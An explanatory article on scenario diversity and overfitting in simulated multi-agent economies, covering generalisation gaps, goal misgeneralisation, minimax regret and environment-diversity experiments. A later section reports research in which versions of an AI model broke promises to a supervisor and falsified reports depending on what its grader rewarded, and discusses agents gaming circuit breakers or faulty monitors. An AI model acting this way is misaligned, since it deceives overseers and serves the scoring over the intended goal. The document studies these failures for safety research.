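# Scenario diversity in simulated multi-agent economies

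## What is a simulated economy, and how can an agent overfit to it?

A simulated economy is a computer program in which several agents produce, trade or share resources under set rules. Researchers use such programs to train AI agents and to test rules such as taxes or trading halts before anyone applies them to a real market. Each agent follows a policy, a usually learned rule that turns what it observes into an action. A scenario is one full setting of the program, covering what the agents own at the start, which rules apply, who the other agents (the co-players) are, and what changes during the run.

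Scenario diversity means training and testing across many such settings instead of one, to prevent overfitting. A policy overfits when it does well in its training scenarios because of features that other scenarios lack. For example, it might have learned to spend most of its money on the first day, which works only for an agent that starts rich. Rules can overfit too. A tax rate that gives good results in one simulated town may work only because of features specific to that town.

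### Why researchers want to test agent markets

AI agents have begun to deal with one another directly. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) describe a new economic layer in which agents transact at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight. They call a set of linked digital markets in this layer a sandbox economy, and they classify such economies by origin and permeability. People may build a sandbox economy on purpose, or it may emerge as companies adopt agents. Its permeability is how far events inside it can affect the human economy, and the reverse. Unless something changes, they expect a vast, highly permeable economy to emerge by accident.

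Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading algorithms set off a sudden market collapse, as a warning. In a permeable agent economy, a similar crash could spread to ordinary people's finances. They therefore recommend pilot programmes, supervised by regulators, that each run a small agent economy on a limited task, such as managing a campus energy grid or sharing out water in one farming district.

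*Distributional AGI Safety*, a companion paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), starts from the possibility that general intelligence will first appear in a network of narrower agents, with no single system possessing it. Safety work would then have to cover the market in which those agents trade. The paper proposes insulating that market from the open internet and the financial system, with monitored gates for whatever goes in or out and safeguards including circuit breakers (automatic halts). It acknowledges that a fully sealed market is safer but less realistic, and suggests prototyping and evaluating several market designs, beginning with narrow ones.

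Both papers are proposals, and both depend on sandbox results carrying over to the outside world. Little testing of this kind has been done so far. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation in August 2026, Anderson argued that a group of agents often lacks the safety properties of its members. He found almost no multi-agent evaluations in system cards, the documents developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. Apart from some basic tests in one card, the only one was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated economy in which models run competing businesses.

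### One step of a simulated economy

Karten, Crow and Jin (2026), in *Agent Bazaar*, built a market small enough to follow by hand. Five firms, each run by a language model, sell a single good to 50 simulated consumers for 365 days. Every firm starts with 500 in cash. Each day goes like this:

1. Each firm observes yesterday's prices at a random sample of competitors, its own stock and cash, the cost of a unit of supply (1.0) and a record of its recent days.
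2. All the firms act at once, each setting a price and ordering supply.
3. The market clears. A random number of consumers arrive, and each compares a few firms picked at random and buys from the cheapest.
4. The program updates resources, adding revenue and subtracting the cost of supply and 2 in daily overhead.
5. The program applies the rules. It takes a tax in proportion to cash held, and a firm with less than zero cash goes bankrupt and leaves for good.

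Suppose the tax is 1 per cent and a firm with 500 in cash orders 20 units. If it sells 15 of them at a price of 2, it takes in 30, pays 20 for supply, 2 in overhead and 5 in tax, and ends the day 3 ahead with some stock left. If it undercuts its rivals at 0.90 and sells all 20, it takes in 18 and loses 9. A firm can survive many such days, but when every firm answers a price cut with a deeper one, most of them eventually fail. The market was built to study this kind of crash.

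The usual formal description of such a loop is a Markov game. At each step the economy is in some state s, here everyone's cash, stock and prices. The agents choose a joint action a, the next state depends only on s, a and chance, and each agent receives a reward r, here its profit. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, add a set of free parameters θ to the rule that produces the next state. Fixing θ picks out one particular game from a whole family. They list the co-players separately; folding them into θ as well makes θ a complete scenario. The expected return of a policy π in that scenario is then

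V(π, θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, γ is a discount factor (at most 1) that gives later rewards less weight, and E is the average over the chance events of a run. A scenario distribution p gives each scenario a probability, and the policy's overall score is

J(π, p) = Σ p(θ) · V(π, θ), summed over all scenarios θ.

An agent's score depends on both its policy and the distribution of scenarios it is scored on. Suppose a policy earns 90 in a calm market and 10 in a crash. If nine scenarios in ten are calm, it scores 82. If only half are calm, the same policy scores 50. Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* that the choice of training distribution determines which kind of generalisation the training aims at.

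### Three things to vary

Starting resources are the simplest part of θ to change. In *Market-Bench* (2026), 20 language-model retailers bid for stock and resell it. Their combined opening funds are 1.5 times the total value of the suppliers' catalogue, which is 300,000, so each retailer starts with 22,500. With a multiplier of 0.5, the retailers together could not afford the whole catalogue at its base prices, so they would face a different problem.

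A circuit breaker freezes an agent or halts a market when a measured quantity crosses a threshold. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) uses one in SWARM, its simulation. The simulation estimates the probability that each interaction is harmful, and an agent's toxicity is the average of those probabilities over the interactions that went ahead. In the strictest scenario, the breaker freezes an agent for a set period once its running toxicity passes 0.35. In other scenarios the threshold is between 0.60 and 0.80, and the baseline scenario has no breaker. The threshold is a governance parameter, meaning a number that sets a rule, like a tax rate or the probability of an audit.

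The remaining change happens during a run. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), a language model manages the finances of a simulated consumer lender that opens with $15 million in cash and 5,000 borrowers. The run lasts 132 months and includes expansions and recessions, so a habit that makes money in an expansion also has to work in a recession.

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, require the parameters to stay fixed within a run, while Samvelyan and colleagues let them differ at every step. The two approaches agree if θ holds the whole schedule of parameter values, including any mid-run shifts. For example, "audit probability 0.10 until day 180, then 0.25" is one scenario, and moving the change to day 90 makes another.

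### Ten seeds are not ten scenarios

A seed is the number that fixes the random events of a run. In the five-firm market, a new seed changes how many consumers turn up on day 12 and which firms they compare, but not the 500 in cash, the tax or the rivals. In SWARM, Aiersilan and Savitt run each of seven scenarios with five seeds, so the 35 runs cover only seven scenarios. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, every trial uses the same configuration with different random noise, so averaging over five trials gives a steadier score, but only for one company with one opening balance sheet.

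Repeating a run with different random seeds shows how much the results vary by chance. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes experiments in which researchers ran one learning algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the runs into two groups of five. The two groups' average learning curves could look as if they came from different algorithms. A difference between two policies compared on only a couple of seeds may therefore be due to chance.

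More seeds cannot, however, make up for missing scenarios, and a little arithmetic shows why. Suppose a policy's true return varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 20 points, and luck within a scenario adds a standard deviation of 10. With S scenarios drawn at random from p and K seeds in each, the average score estimates J(π, p) with variance

20²/S + 10²/(S·K).

Running ten seeds of one scenario gives a variance of 410, or a typical error of about 20 points. Running one seed in each of ten scenarios takes the same number of runs but gives a variance of 50, or a typical error of about 7. Even a thousand seeds of the single scenario would leave an error of about 20. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents tested on generated maps: more training seeds reduce the error from variation between training runs, more maps reduce the error from variation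 between maps, and more episodes reduce the error from noise in the test episodes.

The word "seed" can mislead unless we know what the seed controls in a given experiment. In Procgen, a set of video games that researchers use as a benchmark, the seed generates the level itself, so 200 seeds produce 200 different levels. Kirk and colleagues treat such a seed as part of the scenario, and a seed that only drives chance events as noise.

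Not every change to θ produces a new challenge. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, had 100 language-model agents run a simulated town and gave 20 of them an extra 5,000 Nepalese rupees. After 311 more time steps, those agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. If agents hoard like this, scenarios that differ only in how much cash the agents have may test nearly the same behaviour.

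### The generalisation gap

To detect overfitting, researchers keep some scenarios out of training and tuning and use them only for testing. These are the held-out scenarios. If p is the training distribution and q the held-out one, the generalisation gap is

G(π) = J(π, p) − J(π, q).

Some invented scores show how to read it:

| Policy | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one scenario | 95 | 40 | 55 |
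| Trained on fifty scenarios | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Acts at random | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Trained on fifty scenarios, tested on easier ones | 80 | 86 | −6 |

The policy trained on one scenario has the best training score in the table but loses more than half of it on the held-out scenarios. The policy trained on fifty scenarios scores 15 points lower in training and 32 points higher on the held-out scenarios. The random policy has no gap between its training and held-out scores, but it is useless. In the last row, the held-out test is easier than training, which hides any loss from the change of scenario. This is an easy mistake to make with a simulated economy, because a held-out scenario with more starting cash may let any competent agent make more profit.

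Kirk and colleagues discuss these weaknesses and recommend judging a policy first by its held-out score, with the gap as a supplement. A buyer who must deploy an agent in an unfamiliar market may still reasonably prefer a slightly weaker policy with a small gap, since its results are less likely to differ from those in testing. When the test scenarios are the same as the training scenarios, the gap is zero by construction, however many seeds the experimenters run.

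### What can overfit, and to what

An agent can overfit to its environment. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a test of this on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The experimenters divided the task into regions and multiplied the reward in some of them by a random number between −1 and 1, creating a pattern that was not worth learning. Agents could still memorise the training seeds perfectly, but they failed on the test seeds as the share of randomised regions rose. In an economy, an agent could memorise the date of a recession or the size of the opening balance. It could also learn a proxy goal, which calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training scenarios but not in all.

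An agent can also overfit to its co-players. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) showed this for agents that learn side by side, each treating the others as part of the environment. Its measure, joint-policy correlation, compares how well agents do with partners from their own training run and with partners from a separate run of the same algorithm. Here, a new seed does make a new scenario if it changes how the co-players were trained, because the agent then faces different co-players.

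Outcomes in markets run by language models depend heavily on which agents take part. With otherwise identical rules, Karten and colleagues found that 87 per cent of firms went bankrupt when Gemini 3 Flash ran all five, 67 per cent with GPT 5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A policy trained among the Sonnet firms would rarely encounter a price war. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that a pricing agent facing two rivals confined to a grid of prices took 89 per cent of industry profit by pricing just below their lowest price. When three agents of its type competed with each other, their shares were 42, 34 and 23 per cent. These were single runs, so the exact figures mean little, but noise alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

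Varying the environment and the co-players separately can miss the scenario where a policy does worst. Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of four environments and three co-players, using made-up values of regret, the amount by which a policy's return falls short of the best achievable in a scenario. Pairing the environment and the co-player that each have the highest average regret gives a regret of 0.4. The largest regret in the grid, 0.6, comes from a different environment paired with a different co-player.

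Finally, a governance parameter can overfit to the simulation it was tuned in, even when no agent learns anything. Trying five thresholds and keeping the best is a form of fitting, and the same gap applies, with the welfare of the whole economy in place of one agent's return. In *EconGym*, Mi, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this criticism of the AI Economist, a well-known system that learned tax policy in a world where agents gather wood and stone. They say that what it learned transfers poorly to real conditions, and that policies designed for one economic problem alone often fail once other parts of the economy can change. They make these claims to motivate a broader simulator and do not measure either effect.

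In SWARM, Aiersilan and Savitt tested a rule that charges agents for the harm they are expected to cause. With scripted agents that could not adapt, raising the charge cut total welfare from +262 to −67 and did not change toxicity. Anyone tuning the charge on that population would set it to zero. But in companion experiments where the system could also adapt which interactions it accepted, the charge lowered toxicity and raised welfare. The regulators' pilots that Tomašev and colleagues propose could overfit in the same way. An audit rate tuned on one campus grid with one set of agents is fitted to both, so it needs testing on held-out scenarios before a city adopts it.

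## What has a policy learned from the scenarios it was trained on?

Testing an agent on held-out scenarios helps only if a wrong policy would do badly in them. Two policies may follow different goals and still take the same action in every training scenario. They earn the same rewards, so training favours neither. If the held-out scenarios come from the same range, the two policies score the same there as well, and the generalisation gap is zero for both.

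*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces the problem with a well-known case from a video game. Researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run right. As long as the coin stayed there, the agent's score looked the same as that of an agent that had learned to pursue the coin.

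Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal. An incompetent agent that has never encountered a recession loses money in one, whereas an agent with the wrong goal may trade skilfully through the recession towards something its designers did not want. Varied training could make this worse if it makes the agent skilful in more situations without correcting its goal.

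### A trader under a circuit breaker

A circuit breaker like the one in SWARM freezes a trading agent if the agent's harm level (the average probability that a deal does damage) passes a threshold. Riskier deals bring more trade. Suppose that welfare rises with the harm level up to 0.50 and falls after that, because the damage then outweighs the extra trade. The designers' intended goal is to maximise welfare, which means a harm level of 0.50, or the threshold if that is lower, since a frozen agent can't trade. The proxy goal is to stay just under the threshold, whatever its value.

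| Breaker threshold | Harm level under the intended goal | Harm level under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

(The table ignores the hair's breadth between "at" and "just under".)

Now suppose the designers vary the threshold during training. If they draw it from 0.20 to 0.35, the two goals always call for the same behaviour. Doubling the width of the range, to 0.20 to 0.50, doesn't change this, and a million draws from it would be no more informative than ten. But if they draw uniformly from 0.20 to 0.80, half of the scenarios have a threshold above 0.50, and in those an agent that follows the proxy does too much harm and earns less than it could.

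Held-out testing has the same limitation. A team that trains on thresholds between 0.20 and 0.50 might hold out 0.22, 0.31 and 0.44, measure no gap, and conclude that the agent can handle unfamiliar thresholds. If a regulator who wants fewer interruptions then sets the threshold at 0.75, the agent's harm level also rises to 0.75.

Varying something that neither goal depends on does not help either. Opening cash of 500, 5,000 or 50,000 makes three scenarios, but if the threshold stays at 0.35, an agent following either goal would hold its harm at 0.35 in all of them. Shifting the threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 mid-run is equally uninformative here, but shifting it from 0.40 to 0.70 would expose the proxy.

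### When does a scenario tell two goals apart?

We can see which thresholds matter in the trader's case because we know the proxy, but designers usually don't know what proxy their agent might pick up. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) therefore sets up the problem for an arbitrary pair of goals.

Let R be the intended goal and R̃ the proxy, each written as a reward function. The expected return V(π, θ) now carries a superscript for the goal that supplies the rewards. Returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The regret of a policy under the intended goal is

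G^R(π, θ) = max V^R(π′, θ) − V^R(π, θ),

where the maximum runs over all policies π′. The two kinds of scenario are then as follows.

- A scenario is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal there for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal.
- A scenario is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal there for the proxy has a regret of more than C under the intended goal.

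The definitions are deliberately asymmetric between the two goals. They depend on whether training in a scenario can penalise an agent for pursuing the proxy, not on whether an agent pursuing the intended goal would do badly by the proxy's standard.

The constant C excludes scenarios where the conflict is trivial. With a threshold of 0.51, the trader following the proxy exceeds the ideal harm level by 0.01 and loses almost nothing. If C is 0.1, that scenario belongs to neither class.

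Abdel Sadek and colleagues then compare two scenario distributions. Distinguishing scenarios have a total probability of α in training and a larger probability, β, in deployment. The dangerous case is when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1, so the goals almost never conflict in training but almost always do in deployment.

### How rare is too rare?

If training always found the best policy, any positive α would be enough, because a policy that loses some return in even one scenario in a million is not the best. Real training falls short of this, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues include a training error ε, which means training can produce any policy whose average return is within ε of the highest possible.

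Their first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximises average return over a fixed scenario distribution. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy that training may produce is optimal for the proxy in deployment but falls more than βC short of the best return under the intended goal.

The proof uses a policy that does what is best for the proxy in every scenario and, when a scenario is C-distinguishing, does so at a cost greater than C.

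1. In the non-distinguishing training scenarios, this policy loses nothing.
2. In the distinguishing ones it loses at most 1, because returns lie between 0 and 1.
3. Its average loss in training is therefore at most α. Since α ≤ ε, the policy counts as near-optimal.
4. In deployment it loses more than C in a share β of scenarios, or more than βC on average.

Step 2 assumes the worst. If we know that the proxy costs some smaller amount c in each distinguishing scenario, its average training loss is αc, and it survives as long as

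α ≤ ε / c.

Suppose the trader that follows the proxy loses 0.4 of its return whenever the threshold is above 0.50, and the training error is 0.02. Then the proxy survives training as long as distinguishing scenarios make up at most 0.02 / 0.4 = 5 per cent of the training scenarios. At exactly 5 per cent, the policy is 0.02 short of the best in training. If nine in ten deployment scenarios are distinguishing, it will be 0.36 short in deployment. If training thresholds are drawn uniformly from 0.20 upwards, the designers could extend the range to 0.515 and still be under the 5 per cent limit.

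The flat loss of 0.4 makes the designers' task look too easy. It would be more natural for the loss to grow as the threshold rises above 0.50. Suppose it is zero at 0.50 and increases with the square of the distance, reaching 0.4 at 0.80. If thresholds were drawn uniformly from 0.20 to 0.68, 37.5 per cent would be above 0.50, but the proxy's average loss in training would be only 0.018, so it would pass. Extending the range to 0.80 raises the average loss to about 0.067, and the proxy fails. Counting distinguishing scenarios is therefore not enough, because a few in which the proxy's loss is large can raise the average more than many in which it is small.

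The theorem proves that a bad outcome is possible but does not give its probability. Many policies may lie within ε of the best, and which one training returns depends on what the learning algorithm tends to learn first, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out of the model. An agent could therefore learn the intended goal without any distinguishing scenarios, though this seems optimistic in the trader's case. "Stay just under the threshold" is a simple rule, whereas the intended goal also involves the number 0.50, which an agent trained only on thresholds below 0.50 has never needed.

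### What minimax regret rules out

Average return is forgiving because a large loss in a rare scenario hardly changes it. The alternative that Abdel Sadek and colleagues study is minimax expected regret: choose the policy whose regret is smallest under the scenario distribution that is worst for it,

min over π of [ max over Λ of G^R(π, Λ) ],

where Λ is any distribution over the available scenarios and G^R(π, Λ) is the average regret under it. An average can never exceed its largest term, so the worst distribution puts all its weight on the scenarios where the policy has the most regret.

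Their second theorem is that any policy within ε of the minimax optimum is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the deployment distribution over those scenarios. To see why, assume that the agent can observe which scenario it is in. Some policy then acts optimally in every scenario, so its worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε in every scenario, however rare, so its average regret is also at most ε under any deployment distribution.

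In the trader's case, the proxy has a regret of 0.4 at a threshold of 0.80, far more than 0.02. Approximate minimax regret therefore excludes it, even if only one random draw in a million would have that threshold.

The guarantee depends on several conditions, and a simulated economy strains most of them.

**A search for high regret can find only scenarios that the simulator can run.** If the simulator accepts no threshold above 0.50, the search cannot find a scenario with a higher one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train a policy in distinguishing scenarios once they have identified them, but not that anyone knows in advance which scenarios those are.

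**The reward has to be right at high thresholds too.** Designers may have written the reward with low thresholds in mind. Suppose they reward the trader for trade volume and leave out harm, because the breaker always kept harm low in their tests. At a threshold of 0.80, that reward is highest at a harm level of 0.80. Training on such scenarios would then reinforce the proxy, and the measured regret would be zero.

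**The agent has to know its scenario**, but traders rarely do. In the five-firm market from the previous section, a firm sees yesterday's prices at a sample of competitors but not how those competitors decide. When part of the scenario is hidden, there may be no single policy that is optimal everywhere, and the bound grows by the smallest worst-case regret that any fixed policy can achieve. If that regret is already 0.3, we can infer little from a guarantee of 0.32 about which goal the agent has.

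The theorem assumes a perfect search for the worst distribution of scenarios. If the search is imperfect, the bound worsens in proportion to the search's shortfall.

Minimising worst-case regret is also safer than maximising worst-case return, because in some scenarios no policy can do well. A trader that starts nearly bankrupt in a deep recession will earn little whatever it does. That scenario sets the worst-case return, so a policy can waste large opportunities elsewhere without lowering it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that an agent trained to maximise worst-case return can still misgeneralise. Regret avoids this problem because it measures each return against the best achievable in the same scenario.

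### Three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in randomly generated grid mazes to find out whether real training goes wrong in the way the first theorem allows. The mazes test the argument about rare scenarios, but they have a single agent and no trade or prices, so applying the results to markets is an inference.

Each maze game has a built-in proxy goal. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese is usually in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works as well as "go to the cheese". In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese and a dish are usually in the same place. In Keys and Chests, the mouse uses keys to open chests, and only opening chests earns reward. Ordinary mazes contain 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key is sensible. Distinguishing mazes contain 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that keeps collecting keys wastes time.

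The experimenters varied α from 0.00001 to 0.1, and added runs with no distinguishing mazes and runs with only distinguishing mazes. They then tested every trained policy on 256 distinguishing mazes. The baseline method was domain randomisation, which trains on scenarios drawn at random from a fixed distribution.

| Game | Proxy | Share of distinguishing mazes that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|
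| Cheese in the Corner | Go to the corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Go to the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | about 10% |

With smaller shares, return on the distinguishing mazes fell. The mice could still navigate well. They did well in ordinary mazes, and in the distinguishing ones they went efficiently to the corner, earning high returns as measured by the proxy.

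Two of the three games needed a share ten times as large as the third did, so no single percentage is safe in general. An earlier experiment that Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite had prevented the coin problem in a modified version of that video game with a share of 2 per cent. Longer training helped slightly in Cheese on a Dish, as one would expect if it lowers ε. Still, a designer who draws scenarios at random, without knowing the proxy, has no particular reason to expect as many as 10 per cent of them to expose it.

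The team compared this baseline with two regret-based methods, which concentrate training on mazes where the current policy seems to fall furthest short of the best possible return. One method only replays mazes it has already drawn, while the other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to them. Both need an estimate of the best possible return in each maze. The team tried two estimates, the highest return the agent had achieved in that maze and the exact optimum, which they computed with a graph algorithm.

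In most cases, the regret-based methods selected distinguishing mazes far more often than chance would, which was enough to correct the policy's goal. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them succeeded when 1 per cent of mazes were distinguishing, a share at which domain randomisation had failed, and some succeeded with a smaller share. ACCEL with the exact optimum succeeded in all three games at every positive share tested, down to one maze in 100,000.

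The improvement was gradual. In Cheese in the Corner, the experimenters also moved the cheese from square to square within single mazes. Policies trained with the better methods, or with a larger α, found the cheese in more positions. An agent can therefore learn something between "go to the corner" and "go to the cheese", and a test with the cheese one square from the corner would miss most of the problem.

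The weaker methods failed once distinguishing mazes became rare enough, because a method that replays mazes has nothing useful to replay until it draws a distinguishing one at random. When the training distribution contained none (α = 0), success depended on whether edits could turn an ordinary maze into a distinguishing one. The standard edits could not, but ACCEL prevented misgeneralisation when the team allowed edits that could.

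A more worrying failure occurred in Keys and Chests, where ACCEL did worse than plain domain randomisation when it had to estimate the best return from experience. A mouse rarely earns a high return by chance in a maze with only three chests, so ACCEL underestimated the best return possible there. This made the regret look small, so ACCEL passed over these mazes, even though they were the ones that mattered.

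That result is the most relevant to simulated economies. Keys and Chests is the only one of the three games in which the shift is in relative scarcity, as when a trader that learned in a cash-poor economy moves to a cash-rich one. A market also has no equivalent of the graph algorithm, because the best achievable profit depends on what the co-players do, and they may be learning too. Designers would therefore have to rely on the kind of estimate that went wrong.

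### Does robustness show that an agent understands the economy?

We have seen that certain scenarios rule out certain policies. One can also start from a policy that performs well under many changes and work out what it must contain. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent with bounded regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates its data. For an optimal agent, the model is exact.

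A causal model represents what would change if someone intervened, not just which things occur together. Suppose recessions bring both low prices and many defaults in every training scenario. A lender could do fine in training by treating low prices as a warning of defaults. But if a glut lowers prices in a new scenario without raising defaults, that lender will turn away good customers. To keep regret low whether prices fall because of a recession or a glut, the lender has to learn that recessions cause the defaults and low prices do not.

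The proof shows how to infer the model from the agent's choices. If we mix two shifts in varying proportions, at some point the agent switches from one action to another, and the switching point reveals how likely it considers each outcome. With enough shifts, an observer can reconstruct the causal structure, or an approximation of it if the agent is slightly suboptimal.

The assumptions are demanding:

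- The agent knows its payoff function, and for each shift we have the policy it adopts once it has adapted to that shift.
- The shifts include interventions on each of the variables that matter, and mixtures of them.
- The best action differs between some of the shifts. Otherwise an agent could do well with one fixed habit and no model at all.
- The agent's decision does not influence the other variables that determine its payoff.
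- The result holds for almost all such decision problems, leaving out coincidences in which effects cancel exactly.

The fourth assumption excludes most trading. A forecaster who chooses whether to carry an umbrella does not affect the weather, but a firm that cuts its price affects its rivals' prices, its own sales and perhaps who goes bankrupt. The theorem therefore gives reason to expect that broad robustness requires causal knowledge in simulated economies, but does not prove it. Coping with five breaker thresholds also falls far short of coping with the set of shifts that the theorem requires.

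A causal model also doesn't determine what the agent is trying to do. A trader could know exactly how harm above 0.50 reduces welfare and still keep its harm level just under that threshold. If it pursued that proxy well under enough shifts, we could infer by the same reasoning that it has a good model of whatever the proxy depends on.

### Proxies that pay in every scenario

Everything above assumes that pursuing the proxy is suboptimal in at least one scenario. That assumption fails if the agent's goal is to earn a high score from its grader, the process that assigns its rewards. In training, the grader's score is the reward, so pursuing this goal is optimal in every training scenario by definition, and α stays at zero however many resources, thresholds and mid-run shifts the designers add. Minimax regret doesn't help either, because regret is measured in the same rewards.

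*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper behind the coin example, makes this argument about language models. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. When a model has learned a proxy, the usual remedy is to add training inputs on which the proxy and the intended goal diverge. They warn that this may fail for reward-seeking, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will score just as well on the new inputs.

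Because behaviour in training cannot separate the two goals, the team varied the model's beliefs instead. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of synthetic documents, such as memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards some behaviour and a developer that prefers the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same task. A model that serves its developer should follow the developer's supposed preference in both cases, and a reward-seeking model should follow the grader's.

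The experiments gave the grader and another party conflicting preferences because a simpler version had been misleading. When documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing, so a model that did what the grader liked might have been trying to please the user. The experiments also left the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model may recognise a test when they are stated there. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

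Højmark and colleagues applied the method to intermediate versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. In one task the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then could not finish the job without it. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when its documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9 per cent of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, respectively, so the late version's honesty depended much more on which grader the documents described.

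The pattern also appeared in a task about falsifying reports and in neutral coding-style choices, where the grader's influence grew between the early and late versions while preferences among the other parties changed little. But on two of the four main coding tests, the growth was smaller and the evidence was mixed. The team limits its claims to the tasks it tested and cannot rule out that an unnoticed feature of the documents favoured one party.

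*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The o3 result is therefore good evidence that training can produce reward-seeking, but not that it always does.

There is some reason to think that more varied training would make such a proxy more likely. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, divides an agent's training runs into those in which it reasons about the grader and those in which it relies on a skill specific to the task. Each approach improves with use, and training makes whichever earns more reward more frequent. Improvement in one environment also partly carries over to similar ones.

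For a trader, learning to buy stock early in a boom helps only in economies with booms, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the scoring program counts and delivering that, helps in all of them. Each environment the designers add gives reward-seeking more practice but may give the boom strategy none. In the toy model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if there are enough different environments, provided that it gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as the specific skills do.

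Both provisos are open to dispute. One commenter on the post suggested that drives tied to a context could be easier to learn, because they bring the most effective strategies to mind. Another pointed out that if reasoning about the grader only works on top of the specific skill, it may not be worthwhile. The model also makes assumptions that its author admits are unrealistic, including that improving at a task directly does not improve the reward-seeking approach to it.

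Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general, formal framework for measuring the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The team has checked the framework on actual training runs and proposes using such measurements to test arguments that have so far been qualitative. The toy model's hypothesis about variety still needs a test of that kind. The o3 experiment followed one run over time and did not compare narrow with varied training, so it does not test the hypothesis.

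In a simulated economy, varied scenarios can remove a proxy tied to a feature of the economy, such as a breaker threshold or the scarcity of cash, if that feature varies enough, but they cannot remove a proxy tied to the scoring. Designers might try to stage a conflict, for instance by having the harm monitor fail so that recorded harm no longer matches actual harm. If they reward the agent based on recorded harm, they teach it to exploit the fault. If they measure actual harm some other way and base the reward on that, an agent that correctly guesses how it is being scored will behave perfectly.

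## Does training in more varied environments help agents in new ones?

In most controlled experiments with several learning agents, agents trained on many layouts of a game did better in unfamiliar layouts of the same game, though they often did worse in familiar ones. It is less clear how well such training prepares an agent for unfamiliar co-players. The experiments use grid games and driving simulators, with no prices or money, so the results apply to markets only by analogy.

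### From one level to 10,000

*Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) measured how much variety agents need in four games. Each game has many levels, which share the same rules but differ in their layout of walls, objects and starting positions.

- **HarvestPatch** (six players): each player earns a point per apple. Apples grow back faster when others are standing nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers.
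- **Traffic Navigation** (eight players): each player heads for its own destination, gaining a point for arriving and losing one for a collision.
- **Overcooked** (two players): the players make tomato soup in a shared kitchen, and both earn 20 points for each soup they deliver.
- **Capture the Flag** (two against two): each team tries to carry off the other's flag.

HarvestPatch is the closest to an economy, because everyone draws on a common resource and each player gains by taking more than its share.

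The team generated levels by computer and trained agents on sets of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. The agents learned by self-play, with copies of one agent filling every position, so only the number of levels varied. The team ran each condition ten times (nine in Capture the Flag) and tested the agents on 100 held-out levels. The table gives the average reward on training levels, then on held-out ones.

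| Training levels | HarvestPatch | Traffic Navigation | Overcooked | Capture the Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 / 97 | 66 / 6 | 360 / 0.4 | 214 / 3 |
| 10 | 115 / 101 | 59 / 28 | 346 / 3 | 222 / 45 |
| 100 | 114 / 110 | 60 / 51 | 352 / 103 | 174 / 129 |
| 1,000 | 114 / 110 | 59 / 59 | 297 / 245 | 159 / 148 |
| 10,000 | 115 / 113 | 59 / 59 | 284 / 274 | 162 / 151 |

In Overcooked, a pair of agents trained in one kitchen almost never delivered a soup in another, and training in ten kitchens barely helped. McKee and colleagues summarise the generalisation gap as approaching zero at around 1,000 levels, but in Overcooked it was still 52 points at 1,000 levels and 10 points at 10,000.

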